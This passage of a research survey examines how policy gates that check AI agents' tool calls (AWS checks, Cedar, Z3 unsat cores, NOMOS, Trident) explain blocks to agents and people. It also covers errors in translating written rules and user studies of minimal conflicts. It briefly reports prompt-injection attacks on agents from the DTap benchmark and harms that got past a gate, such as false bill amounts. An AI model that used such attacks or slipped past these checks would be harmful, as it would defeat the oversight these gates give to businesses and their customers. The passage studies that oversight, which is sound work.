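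Scenarios can be harder to use. In another example from An and colleagues, a chatbot answers that $35.40 isn't enough for a senior to visit a park in the low season. In one scenario the visitor buys discounted credits and gets in, and in the other the visitor uses no credits and admission costs $35.75. Both scenarios also contain values for several other variables, so the reader has to work out that the credits make the difference. An and colleagues needed a paragraph of arithmetic to explain this. AWS suggests having a language model turn such scenarios into one to three short questions for the user. The questions are easier to read, but they come from the language model rather than the solver.

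An and colleagues measured how well a language model can use the findings to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the checks found VALID rose from 9% to 46% after three revisions. The success rate within five revisions depended strongly on the first finding:

| First finding | Answers that became VALID |
|---|---|
| INVALID | 83.3% |
| SATISFIABLE | 68.8% |
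| No translation | 40.0% |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | 24.6% |
| IMPOSSIBLE | 0% |

The same system gave the feedback and judged the revised answers, so these figures measure how often answers passed the check, which may differ from how often they were correct. The zero in the last row is expected because rewriting an answer can't repair contradictory rules. The recommended response to IMPOSSIBLE is to ask the user to clarify, but that often wouldn't help either. A gold customer waiting for a $450 refund can change where the refund goes but can't resolve the conflict between R1 and R3. AWS also says that a persistent IMPOSSIBLE may indicate a problem with the policy, which is more useful advice in this case.

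The second system uses Cedar to check the tool calls themselves. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane wants to view Kevin's photo. One policy permits Jane to do anything with that photo, but another forbids anyone except the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". Cedar denies the request and names the second policy. The response doesn't include the tag or the owner, so a reader has to look up both.

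Cedar reports every forbid that applies, so the explanation depends heavily on how the engineers wrote the rules. Suppose the shop replaced the permits P1 and P2 with one broad permit for refunds and wrote R1, R2 and R4 as forbids. Cedar would still block the $450 refund, but it would report R1 and R2 instead of returning an empty list. However, Cedar skips forbids that it can't evaluate, so a missing approval record could then let the refund through, whereas with permits the same error would lead to a refusal.

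When the list of determining policies is empty, the error is uninformative. AWS gives the example of a permit for refunds under $500. A request for $600 would match no permit and be denied. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* reproduces the error for this kind of denial, which gives the reason as "no determining policies". The error doesn't reveal the limit, so the agent can't tell whether to change the amount, call another tool or give up.

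When an agent asks AWS's gateway which tools it can use, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would always deny. This prevents useless calls, but it also means there is no blocked call for the gateway to report or explain. If a faulty policy denied all refunds, the agent might tell customers that it can't issue refunds, and the shop would have no blocked calls to investigate.

### What reaches a person

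A permission prompt is the most direct explanation for a person. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs agents and can allow a proposed tool call, deny it or prompt the user for confirmation. The decision can depend on fixed safety checks, restrictions on the current run, the user's rules, the selected mode and each tool's default setting. Someone who receives a prompt needs to know which of these caused it. If the cause was the user's own rule, changing that rule may be better than repeatedly approving the same shell command.

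*Trident* (2026) uses prompts more narrowly. Its gate asks the user about a call only if the call complies with a root policy but isn't authorized for the current task. The user's approval covers that exact call once, and the gate checks the call against the root policy again before running it. The user can instead request a change to the task's policy. A language model drafts the change, which takes effect only after a check and the user's confirmation. If all of a call's arguments come from trusted sources, the gate approves it on the user's behalf. This reduces the number of prompts and so the risk of "approval fatigue", which AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval can cause.

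Other people see only the logs. AWS recommends recording each finding with its rules, the application's response, every rewritten answer and the policy version. Its example log entry identifies the supporting rule by a twelve-character code, so an auditor has to look up the rule's text in the right version of the policy. For Cedar-based gates, AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a mode that blocks nothing but records in traces whether each call would pass. An engineer could use these traces to find wrongful blocks before they affect customers. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows that the gateway's ordinary logs aren't enough for this, because they don't distinguish allowed calls from denied ones in this mode. When the gateway enforces its policies, its log entry for a denial with no matching permit contains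 the same "no determining policies" message as the error.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a much more detailed record that connects model calls, tool calls, permission decisions and people's responses. Only the software that hosts the agent can query it. The paper warns that even a complete record doesn't imply that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly. The gate in *AGATE* (2026) keeps the evidence behind every decision, whether it allows or blocks the call. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching to each action a formal proof that the action is safe in the system's current state. A program can check the proof, but people still have to judge whether conditions such as "the owner is the user" capture what safety requires.

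An experiment by Sankar and colleagues illustrates why reviewers need reasons for allowed calls. A language model judged whether the agents' executed calls had broken the written policy. In the runs with feedback, it flagged 97 calls, all of which the gate had allowed. In 22 of these cases, the gate had relied on trusted facts that the model couldn't see. For example, it allowed a phone company's agent to turn on roaming because the records showed that the customer's line was abroad. A human auditor who saw only the conversation could easily make the same mistake.

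Even a perfect explanation of every tool call would not reveal some harm. Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in data from 22.3% to 3.8%. It also cut the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because it didn't let them change records. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

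### Mostly for the agent

The table compares the systems whose reports differ most.

| System | Report on a block | Is it minimal? | Report on a permission | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues | An unsat core | Not necessarily | None | The agent |
| Sankar and colleagues | All failed rules, evidence and a hint | No | An entry in the gate's history | The agent |
| *MENTOR* | Another call or repaired arguments | It gives advice, not reasons | Advice if the call makes no progress | The agent |
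| AWS's checks | Contradicting rules | Sometimes | Supporting rules | The application, which can pass them to a model, a user or a log |
| Cedar | All forbids that applied, or an empty list | No | All permits that applied | The application |

The gates that give the most detailed explanations of a block usually send them to the agent. This is often reasonable, because reporting every denial to a person would mostly waste that person's time. In 1,084 of the 1,613 policy denials in Sankar and colleagues' experiments, about two-thirds, the agent needed to use a different tool, complete an earlier step first or change its arguments, all of which it can do without help. Only 185 denials required the customer's approval.

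The experiments also focus on agents. Winston and colleagues measured tool calls and solved tasks, and An and colleagues measured how often a model's revised answers passed. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, language models simulated both the customer and the screen on which the customer confirms an action. An and colleagues' case study of the airline policy comes closest to a test with people. People used the findings to revise the rules over several hours, but the study measured how accurate the checks became, not how well anyone understood a finding.

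The main exception is rule writers, who can get specific explanations of conflicts, sometimes before an agent has made any calls. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid rule always overrides the permit rule, so the gateway rejects the policies and returns a description of the problem to their author.

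The manager who has to decide on the $450 refund gets much less information. Winston and colleagues' gate might show the agent only one of the conflicts. Sankar and colleagues' gate would show the agent both broken rules, but not the duty to pay the same day. Trident refers some calls to a person, but not those that violate its root policy. If the shop put R1 in that policy, a refund without approval would never reach the manager, the only person who could approve it.

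## Is the explanation true to the rules people wrote?

A solver can check an explanation only against the formal rules and recorded facts it receives, so an error in either can produce an explanation that is precise but wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* treats getting the formal policy right as a separate duty of the people who write it, because no runtime check can restore a condition missing from the formal rules.

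### Translating the rules

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of turning the airline policy into constraints for Z3.

| Method | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the solver code directly | Code that consistently failed on realistic policies | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also repairs its code using Z3's error messages | 50 to 60 lines of valid code | Many essential constraints were missing |
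| AWS's Automated Reasoning tool translates the policy | About 600 lines, with about 95% coverage according to a language-model judge | Many rules were too weak |
| People add instructions to AWS's tool and correct its output | The version used in the gate | It needs manual review |

AWS's tool translated part of the cancellation policy as "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, cancellation is allowed". This formula doesn't restrict older bookings, so for one made three weeks ago, the solver could still set "cancellation allowed" to true, and the gate let the call through. The written policy permits a later cancellation only if the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business flight, or insurance covers the reason. A correct formula has to allow cancellation exactly when the customer booked within the last 24 hours or at least one of those three conditions holds.

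This mistake can occur despite the 95% coverage figure, because coverage normally means that each written requirement has a formal counterpart, and the 24-hour clause had one. Winston and colleagues found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong, so the gate probably did better on that benchmark than it would with a new policy.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that language models usually write valid formal code but often get the meaning wrong. It found no study of open-ended tasks in which the rate of errors in meaning was below 10%. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on safety policies from 16 sources, but a language model judged the results. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a manual check of 50 judgments by a language model found six subtle errors that the model had missed.

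Models do better on narrower tasks. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model fill in a fixed template for each of 714 sentences about who may do what in a software system. An ordinary program then turned the templates into access rules. The researchers marked the results themselves and judged that 31 sentences, or 4.3%, had been misstated. Only 44.5% of the results matched a human annotator's version exactly, but many of the differences were matters of naming or convention. At a 4.3% error rate, a policy of 50 sentences has only about an 11% chance of containing no errors, if errors are independent.

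In 18 of the 31 errors, the translation left out a permission or duty, and in four it dropped a condition. No core can include a duty or condition that isn't in the formal rules. A correct translation can also lose meaning when it is exported to enforcement software. The software that Habib and colleagues used can't check conditions such as "before registration closes", so their ordinary export granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times. They recommend a stricter export, which leaves those permissions out and has the application check the conditions.

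### Rules that can't work

Yu and colleagues measured what goes wrong when a gate enforces rules exactly as a language model wrote them. Their system, NOMOS, extracted 79 candidate rules from *τ²-Bench*'s airline policy and 53 from its retail policy. Structural defects affected 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules, meaning that these rules referred to real tools but couldn't work properly. Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules survived, but most of the others were duplicates, because the model had processed each policy five times.

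The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up a customer by email or by name and zip code. Those lookups are the only ways to authenticate anyone. "The customer is not authenticated" would have been an accurate explanation of every block, but the agent could never have acted on it.

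NOMOS finds such defects with simple checks that need neither a solver nor a language model. The checks use the list of tools and their arguments, plus two tables that people prepare in advance. One lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Exempts that tool |
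| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Removes the tool from the rule, and rejects the rule if no tool is left |
| The rule demands confirmation for lookups that change nothing | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change records |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |

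When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work. But the checks for blocked tools are run on one rule at a time, so two rules can still pass if each blocks the tool the other needs.

These checks don't use the policy text, so a rule can pass all of them and still misstate the policy. NOMOS also replays the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate solved its task, and counts how often each rule would have refused calls to each tool. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool.

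This caught a reversed rule in a phone company's policy. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The compiled rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool for resuming a phone line, but it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so that part of the rule could stay.

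The replay test missed a less drastic error. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that refuses every change to the flights in a basic economy booking, including a change of cabin, which the policy permits. An audit found four wrongful refusals of this kind. Each refusal came with the quoted policy sentence, so it looked justified to anyone who didn't know the clause about cabins. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same error, so people can make it too.

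Despite these flaws, the gate prevented most violations. Judged by the handwritten rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made only a third as many record-changing calls. The starting figures assume that a customer's single "yes" cannot cover several announced changes. If the policy is read to allow this, they are 36.8% and 13.6%.

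Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had failed to encode, one of which governs where a refund may go. In the refund example, this would be like leaving out R2. The gate would still block the $450 refund and correctly report {a, R1, f1, f2}, but once a manager approved it, the money would go to the gift card.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

The language model that supplies the facts for Winston and colleagues' gate can misread the conversation. Suppose a customer writes "yes, that's my order number" and the model records a confirmation. R4 then counts as satisfied, so it doesn't appear in any explanation. Missing a real confirmation is easier to notice, because the customer can object to the core {a, R4, ¬confirmed}.

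Winston and colleagues didn't measure extraction errors separately, but an audit by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the conversation up to a tool call and asked whether the call complied with the policy. In 30 of 159 verdicts, the model made a mistake that can be confirmed from the transcript. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. Yu and colleagues deliberately used a sample with a high share of violations, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

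Fixed programs misread conversations too. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, and it treats a file as named by the user if the file's number appears in a message. In one test, it blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked for. It then let the agent delete file 1, because a "1" appeared in the message as a list number.

An agent may not have access to the facts that determine whether a rule applies. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe an agent that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer at a user's request. One of the three files is a headcount plan restricted to HR and managers, but nothing visible to the agent shows this. Across 300 runs of such cases with five models, the agents broke the policy 95% of the time. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt, without specifying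 which files or people they applied to, reduced this to 41%.

A gate that takes its facts from the conversation has the same limitation. Wu and Gong also tested a checker with full access to the simulated company's records. It classified 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter limited to the visible text. It could identify the decisive facts, for example that a summary drew on an internal financial report and that its recipient was outside the company. It still missed 37 of 304 violations because its formal rules didn't cover them. Real records are less complete than the simulated ones, so a real gate would probably miss more.

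### Terms that need judgment

No fixed check can decide whether something is "reasonable" or "adequate". Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

Suppose the shop also promises to refund "reasonable" return shipping, and an engineer translates this as "at most $30". If the gate blocks a $32 refund, the core will include a limit that appears nowhere in the policy. The engineer could instead add a true/false variable called *reasonable* and have a language model set it. The core would then contain "not reasonable" as a fact, with no reason given.

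*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) at least makes such judgments visible. Its system keeps vague clauses as text and has a language model judge each one, while Z3 handles the logic that connects them. A core from such a system could include the policy's own words and mark the step that depends on a judgment.

Someone still has to decide which conditions need judgment, and language models do this unreliably. Rhodes had four models sort 832 conditions from six sources and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

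The models tended to make the same mistake on the rules of a credit agent. Depending on the model, they classified 29% to 71% of the 24 conditions that needed judgment as ones a fixed check could settle. With so few conditions, the exact percentages are uncertain. One of the agent's rules prohibits setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a core that cited it would only repeat the agent's claim, even though the rule looks easy to check.

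Rhodes proposes accepting a fixed check only if it reads fields the agent can't write, responds to changes in them, and gives the same result when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, this test wrongly accepted three, compared with seven for unanimous agreement among the models. The test also accepted fewer conditions overall, 27% compared with 56%, and left the rest to a judge.

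### A strange core and a missing one

An explanation can also help people find these errors. Suppose the translator reverses R4, the confirmation rule, and writes confirmed → pay instead of pay → confirmed. A confirmation now obliges the shop to pay.

For example, a customer without gold status confirms a $450 refund to the original card, but no manager has approved it. The gate blocks the refund, and {a, R1, f1, f2} is a correct explanation. But the reversed R4 and f5 also force the payment, so there is a second MUS, {R1, R4, f1, f2, f5}. In this MUS, the customer's confirmation helps cause the conflict, which should puzzle anyone who knows the written rules, because a confirmation can only satisfy R4. A rule writer who investigates will probably find the reversed arrow quickly.

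The testing order again determines which core an overseer sees. Testing *a* first gives the core with R4, while testing it last gives the ordinary core and hides the mistake. Running the solver with ¬pay would expose the mistake in either case, because the rules would forbid declining the refund even though the customer isn't a gold customer.

The same reversed rule can also let a payment through. Suppose another customer has not confirmed a $150 refund to the original card. The amount needs no approval, the destination is right, and the reversed R4 requires nothing when the customer hasn't confirmed. The solver returns "satisfiable", and the gate allows a refund that the written R4 forbids. There is no core to inspect, and an overseer who reviews only blocked calls will never see this case.

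An abductive explanation for this payment would be {amount, card}, which could help an auditor who knows R4 notice that the confirmation is missing. But someone would have to request explanations of allowed calls and compare them with the written policy.

### Using explanations to repair rules

Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues automate this kind of debugging in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*. In their system, a language model writes an action theory, a formal description of what each action requires and changes. The system then tests the theory on 20 planning tasks, 10 solvable and 10 unsolvable.

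If the theory makes a solvable task impossible, the system computes a MUS and returns it to the model in plain sentences. In one example, a theory allows stacking a block only if the block is on the table, but picking it up takes it off the table. The MUS contains exactly these two constraints, and the system adds a note that at least one is wrong.

If the theory permits a solution to an impossible task, there is no conflict to explain, so the system instead computes which constraints make the false solution reach the goal. This is the same idea as explaining an allowed refund by the facts that guarantee it.

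The researchers corrupted 40% to 80% of the requirements and effects in the descriptions they gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With explanations, the system reached a fully correct theory in 15 of 18 settings. When the model was told only which task had failed, the system did so in 3 of 18 and usually ended up with rules that made every solvable task impossible. Overly permissive rules remained a problem in a domain whose actions had meaningless names. At the two lower levels of corruption, the theories for that domain solved all 10 solvable tasks but rejected only 6 and 3 of the 10 impossible ones.

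The correct answers in this experiment came from the test tasks because the descriptions were wrong. A shop would need its own cases with known verdicts. For example, "the gate must block an unconfirmed $150 refund" would have been enough to catch the reversed R4.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, look for errors without known answers by comparing two translations. Their system generates compliance tests for agents from written manuals. For each task, a language model writes a list of checks on the agent's tool calls and, independently, a general model of what each tool requires and changes. Z3 then searches for two kinds of disagreement over sequences of up to 16 calls:

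- A sequence passes all the checks but violates a tool's requirements in the general model. The checks may be too weak, or the model too strict.
- A sequence is possible in the general model but fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict, or the model too permissive.

Each disagreement comes with a sequence of calls. A language model decides which translation to correct, and people can review any disagreements that remain after five rounds. If one translation of the shop's policy had R4 right and the other had it reversed, the solver could return the unconfirmed $150 refund as a case the two treat differently. This would expose the permissive error before any customer received money.

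Of 703 generated test cases, 297 passed this comparison. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 and kept 285. They found no case in which both translations contained the same invented content. However, the same model wrote both translations, so it could still misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

### Translating the rules back

People who can't read formulas can check a translation if a program turns it back into ordinary language. The reversed R4 would become "If the customer has confirmed, the shop must pay the refund", which the person who wrote R4 would recognize as wrong.

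*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a language model's translation of a rule into logic. The model translates the rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They used a separate language-comparison model to measure how far the English version drifted in meaning from the original text. The drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the test as for rules that passed.

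However, the reversed R4 could easily pass. Its English version accurately describes the wrong formula, so translating it back into logic would produce the same wrong formula, and the solver would find the two equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions against relying on such round trips to measure correctness. Someone or something still has to compare the English version with the original rule.

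Habib and colleagues had a language model compare each back-translated rule with its source sentence. They added a few fixed checks for errors that back-translation can't reveal. For example, if a permission or duty is missing from the formal rules, there is nothing to translate back, so one check flags any sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" but produced no corresponding rule. Together, these methods flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for a person to review and found 26 of the 31 errors. Roughly a third of the flagged sentences contained an error. In earlier work, the researchers had inserted 120 errors into correct rules, and tests of the rules' structure alone caught only 11 of them.

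## Do people understand a minimal conflict when they see one?

Researchers have rarely checked whether minimality, a mathematical property, helps people understand a conflict. The core {a, R1, f1, f2} looks easy to read because it has only four members and all of them matter, but *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) points out that solver output has received little rigorous study with human readers. The experiments below come from software design, planning, scheduling and puzzles, and none of the participants was overseeing an AI agent.

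### Students and crowdworkers reading cores

*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested unsat cores on students in an upper-level logic course at Brown University. The students used Alloy, a tool that checks software designs expressed as logical constraints. Their task concerned a "Cool Cat Club" made up of the connections of a cat called Kitty Bacon, meaning his friends, their friends and so on. The solver had found that Kitty Bacon could never belong to the club. Alloy highlighted a minimized core with three parts: the definition of connections, the definition of club membership, and a rule that no cat is its own friend.

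The 28 students in this group wrote down why Kitty Bacon was excluded, then chose one of three edits or none. The correct edit added Kitty Bacon to the definition of club membership. Another 35 students did the same task with provenance, which starts from one example and highlights the constraints that force a fact to hold in it. The two provenances they saw both left out the rule against self-friendship, and one also left out the definition of connections.

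| | Core | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed club membership | 64% | 57% |
| Blamed the definition of connections | 96% | 60% |
| Blamed the self-friendship rule | 50% | 26% |
| Changed club membership (correct) | 79% | 66% |
| Changed the definition of connections | 0% | 17% |
| Allowed self-friendship | 4% | 0% |
| Made no edit | 18% | 17% |

Danas and colleagues call the self-friendship rule extraneous and suspect that highlighting it distracted the students. But by their own account of the logic, the conflict depends on this rule, because a cat that could be its own friend could also be among its own connections. The students who blamed the rule had read the core correctly but hadn't narrowed it down to the part that needed changing. Highlighting the rule may even have helped, since nobody in this group made the harmful edit to the definition of connections.

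The 79% is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the core. Every group had highlights, and the three edits offered matched the three highlighted parts, so the students didn't have to come up with a fix. The 13-point lead over provenance could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

Crowdworkers did much worse. Danas and colleagues translated two sets of rules into English, one about an address book and one about a grade book. They trained 320 workers to tell permitted situations from forbidden ones and analyzed the answers of the 192 who did well enough in training. These workers saw a forbidden situation with either a core or a provenance and had to pick the rule that forbade it.

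| | Core | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Both differences are statistically significant. But the question suits provenance better, because it asks for a single culprit and a minimal core doesn't have one. For the address book, the provenance highlighted one rule, so workers only had to copy it, and 46% still chose another. The task itself must therefore be part of the difficulty. An overseer who sees {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} and has to say which rule is at fault faces the same problem, since the answer depends on what the shop wants and not on the logic.

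Danas and colleagues also tested minimal examples. When a design permits something it shouldn't, Alloy can show a case that contains no unnecessary facts. The students had modeled a program that frees unused computer memory but misses objects that refer to each other in a circle. Of the 35 students who received minimal examples, 28 went back to Alloy's ordinary output. Three of the remaining seven correctly banned all circles, and another three banned only objects that refer to themselves, the smallest kind of circle. The largest possible examples worked no better. Of the 15 students who kept using them, two answered correctly.

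A rule writer could make the same mistake with the refund rules. Suppose the smallest case in which R1 and R3 clash is a gold customer with an unapproved refund of $201. Raising the limit in R1 to $250 would fix that case, but the rules would still clash for every refund above $250.

### The missing inference

A core contains the premises of an argument but not the argument. The reader of {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} has five statements and has to work out why they can't all hold:

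1. The customer is a gold customer (f4), so the shop must pay today (R3).
2. The amount is $450 (f1), so the payment needs approval (R1).
3. There is no approval (f2), which contradicts step 2.

Neither "the shop must pay today" nor "the payment needs approval" is in the core. Most managers could probably infer both, but a longer core can require many more inferences, and a set doesn't show which members to combine first.

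This is why the smallest set isn't always the easiest to read. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) gives two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. One uses four known digits and three rules, and the other uses eight known digits and one rule. The second has nine members instead of seven, but it's easier because the reader only has to see that the other eight digits are already taken.

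People also leave out information that a solver needs. In Eiter, Saribatur and Schüller's *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019), ten doctoral students in computer science marked the reasons why grid puzzles had no solution. In one type of puzzle, the player must visit every cell exactly once. Most students marked two dead ends but not the obstacles that create them, which a solver needs to prove the puzzle unsolvable. In another type, one student marked a single obstacle whose removal would have made every cell reachable, which is a correction rather than a conflict. Eiter and colleagues conclude that people differ in what they take "explanation" to mean.

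A manager explaining the blocked refund would likewise say "it's $450 and nobody approved it", without reciting R1. Engineers can imitate this by treating the rules as hard constraints, which shrinks {a, R1, f1, f2} to {a, f1, f2}. The shorter set is better for someone who already knows R1, but a new employee wouldn't know why a $450 refund needs approval.

### Cases on either side of a rule

Another way to explain rules is to show examples of what they permit and forbid. Dyer and colleagues asked 848 people online to work out hidden rules from 12 example cases. Some participants saw only permitted cases. For others, every third case broke exactly one rule and was labeled invalid. Everyone then classified eight new cases as valid or invalid. Classifying new cases is a good test of understanding, much like asking an overseer whether the refund would go through at $150.

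| Hidden rules about | Correct with permitted cases only | Correct with some invalid cases |
|---|---|---|
| A family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| A space journey | 72% | 76% |

These are the scores from the first attempt, with roughly 30 people in each group. Only the 15-point gain is statistically significant by itself. Participants also had to pick the four true rules from a list of eight, and seeing invalid cases made no significant difference to how well they did. So invalid cases may help people judge new cases without helping them state the rule. On a harder set of rules about a town, 29 people who saw both kinds of case did no better than chance.

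None of these participants read a core, and they read no rules before the final test. The result still matters for cores because a solver already finds such cases when it checks that a core is minimal. For {a, R1, f1, f2}, dropping f2 could give a $450 payment with approval, and dropping f1 could give a $200 payment without approval. A gate could show both next to the blocked refund so the manager sees where the limit is. It would first have to check both against all the rules, since a payment that satisfies R1 may still go to a gift card and break R2.

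More elaborate displays didn't reliably help. One version let participants switch between an invalid case and a very similar valid one. It lowered scores on the feeding ritual, significantly on the second attempt, but produced the best results of any version on the space journey. Dyer and colleagues also listened to six students thinking aloud. Those who saw several cases at once assumed that each group illustrated one rule, but the researchers hadn't chosen most of them that way. An overseer could similarly assume that a core covers everything wrong with a refund.

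### Explanations that people like

In several studies, researchers asked people which explanation they preferred or whether an explanation made sense. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers read a conversation in which Alice asks Bob for a different delivery plan and Bob explains why it's impossible. Bob could name a subgoal that every such plan must reach but none can, describe how one or more example plans would fail, or do both.

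In the first comparison, 37 of 39 people chose one of the two shorter explanations over a list of three failed plans. Random choices would have given about 26, so this is good evidence that people dislike long lists of failures. In the second, about three-quarters of 60 people chose one of the two explanations, out of three, that named the subgoal. Random choices would have given two-thirds, so this is very little evidence that people value the subgoal.

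*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) is closer to the refund case. Its agent schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies and incurs a penalty for each policy it breaks. When a user questions a decision, the program forces the opposite decision, computes a new schedule and lists the policies it breaks. For example, nurse Zelda has a certain Saturday off because any other choice would break the policy about her preferred days off.

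Twelve people read two such explanations. For each one, nine said it made sense, and most of the others said they had to read it twice. Three people wanted more information about the first explanation and five about the second. With so few participants, nine out of twelve is compatible with a true share from about 43% to 95%.

The second explanation also shows that this kind of survey can't detect when an explanation claims more than the solver established. The explanation was that if nurse Howard worked the day shift on February 8, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The solver hadn't established this. It had gone five seconds without finding a new schedule, so the program stopped the search and used the latest one. A schedule that broke no policy might still have existed. None of the twelve said the explanation didn't make sense, but they had no way of noticing the problem.

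In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, 11 of 13 participants said that an explained counterexample was definitely or probably easier to understand than a model checker's original output. A model checker is a program that searches a system design for violations of its requirements, and its raw output is an easy baseline to beat. Such surveys can identify explanations that readers find confusing or tedious, but testing whether readers have understood an explanation requires questions with right and wrong answers.

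### Showing the steps

If the difficulty is the missing inference, a program can supply it. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) builds on a method that explains the solution of a logic puzzle as a sequence of small deductions. As with abductive explanations, the program finds the reasons for a fact by negating it and extracting a MUS, but here the MUS can include rules. The program does this for every fact it hasn't yet explained, presents the easiest deduction, adds its conclusion to the known facts and repeats the process.

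Each rule and fact has a weight, and the "easiest" step is the one that uses the lowest total weight. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (2021), a known fact has a weight of 1 and a rule has a weight of 60 or 100, so the program reuses earlier conclusions where it can. For logic puzzles, the clues have higher weights than the simple reasoning tricks that work in every puzzle.

Suppose each of the shop's rules costs 60 and each fact 1. Understanding {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} all at once would cost 123. The three-step version above costs slightly more in total, but its hardest step is only about half as hard:

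| Step | Uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The shop must pay today | R3, f4 | 61 |
| The payment needs approval | "must pay", R1, f1 | 62 |
| Contradiction | "needs approval", f2 | 2 |

The original method could take hours, even for puzzles that people can solve by hand. Gamba and colleagues replaced its many separate searches with a single search for the optimal suitable set, making the method up to 56% faster on average.

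Steps can also come from a solver's proof, as in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*. Raw proofs can contain unnecessary steps, so they need trimming first. The order of the steps also affects what the reader notices. The same five members support a second proof: a $450 refund without approval must not go out (R1, f1, f2), but the shop owes a gold customer the payment today (R3, f4). The first proof ends on the missing approval and the second on the promise to the customer, so a hurried manager could come away from them with different ideas about what to do.

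None of the experiments above gave people the same core with and without its proof, so they don't show how much the proof's steps help. Danas and colleagues' provenance doesn't provide that comparison either, since it highlighted fewer constraints and didn't arrange them into an argument.

The weights are also guesses about what people find difficult. Foschini and colleagues tried to learn them instead. Their program shows a person two explanations of a Sudoku step, and the person picks the better one. If the rejected one uses more rules about rows, for example, the program raises the weights of those rules. Thirty participants trained the program, then compared the explanation it chose with the smallest one at each step of a new puzzle.

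| Comparisons used for training | Preferred the learned choice | Preferred the smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 52% |
| 30 | 71% | 11% |
| 50 | 73% | 13% |

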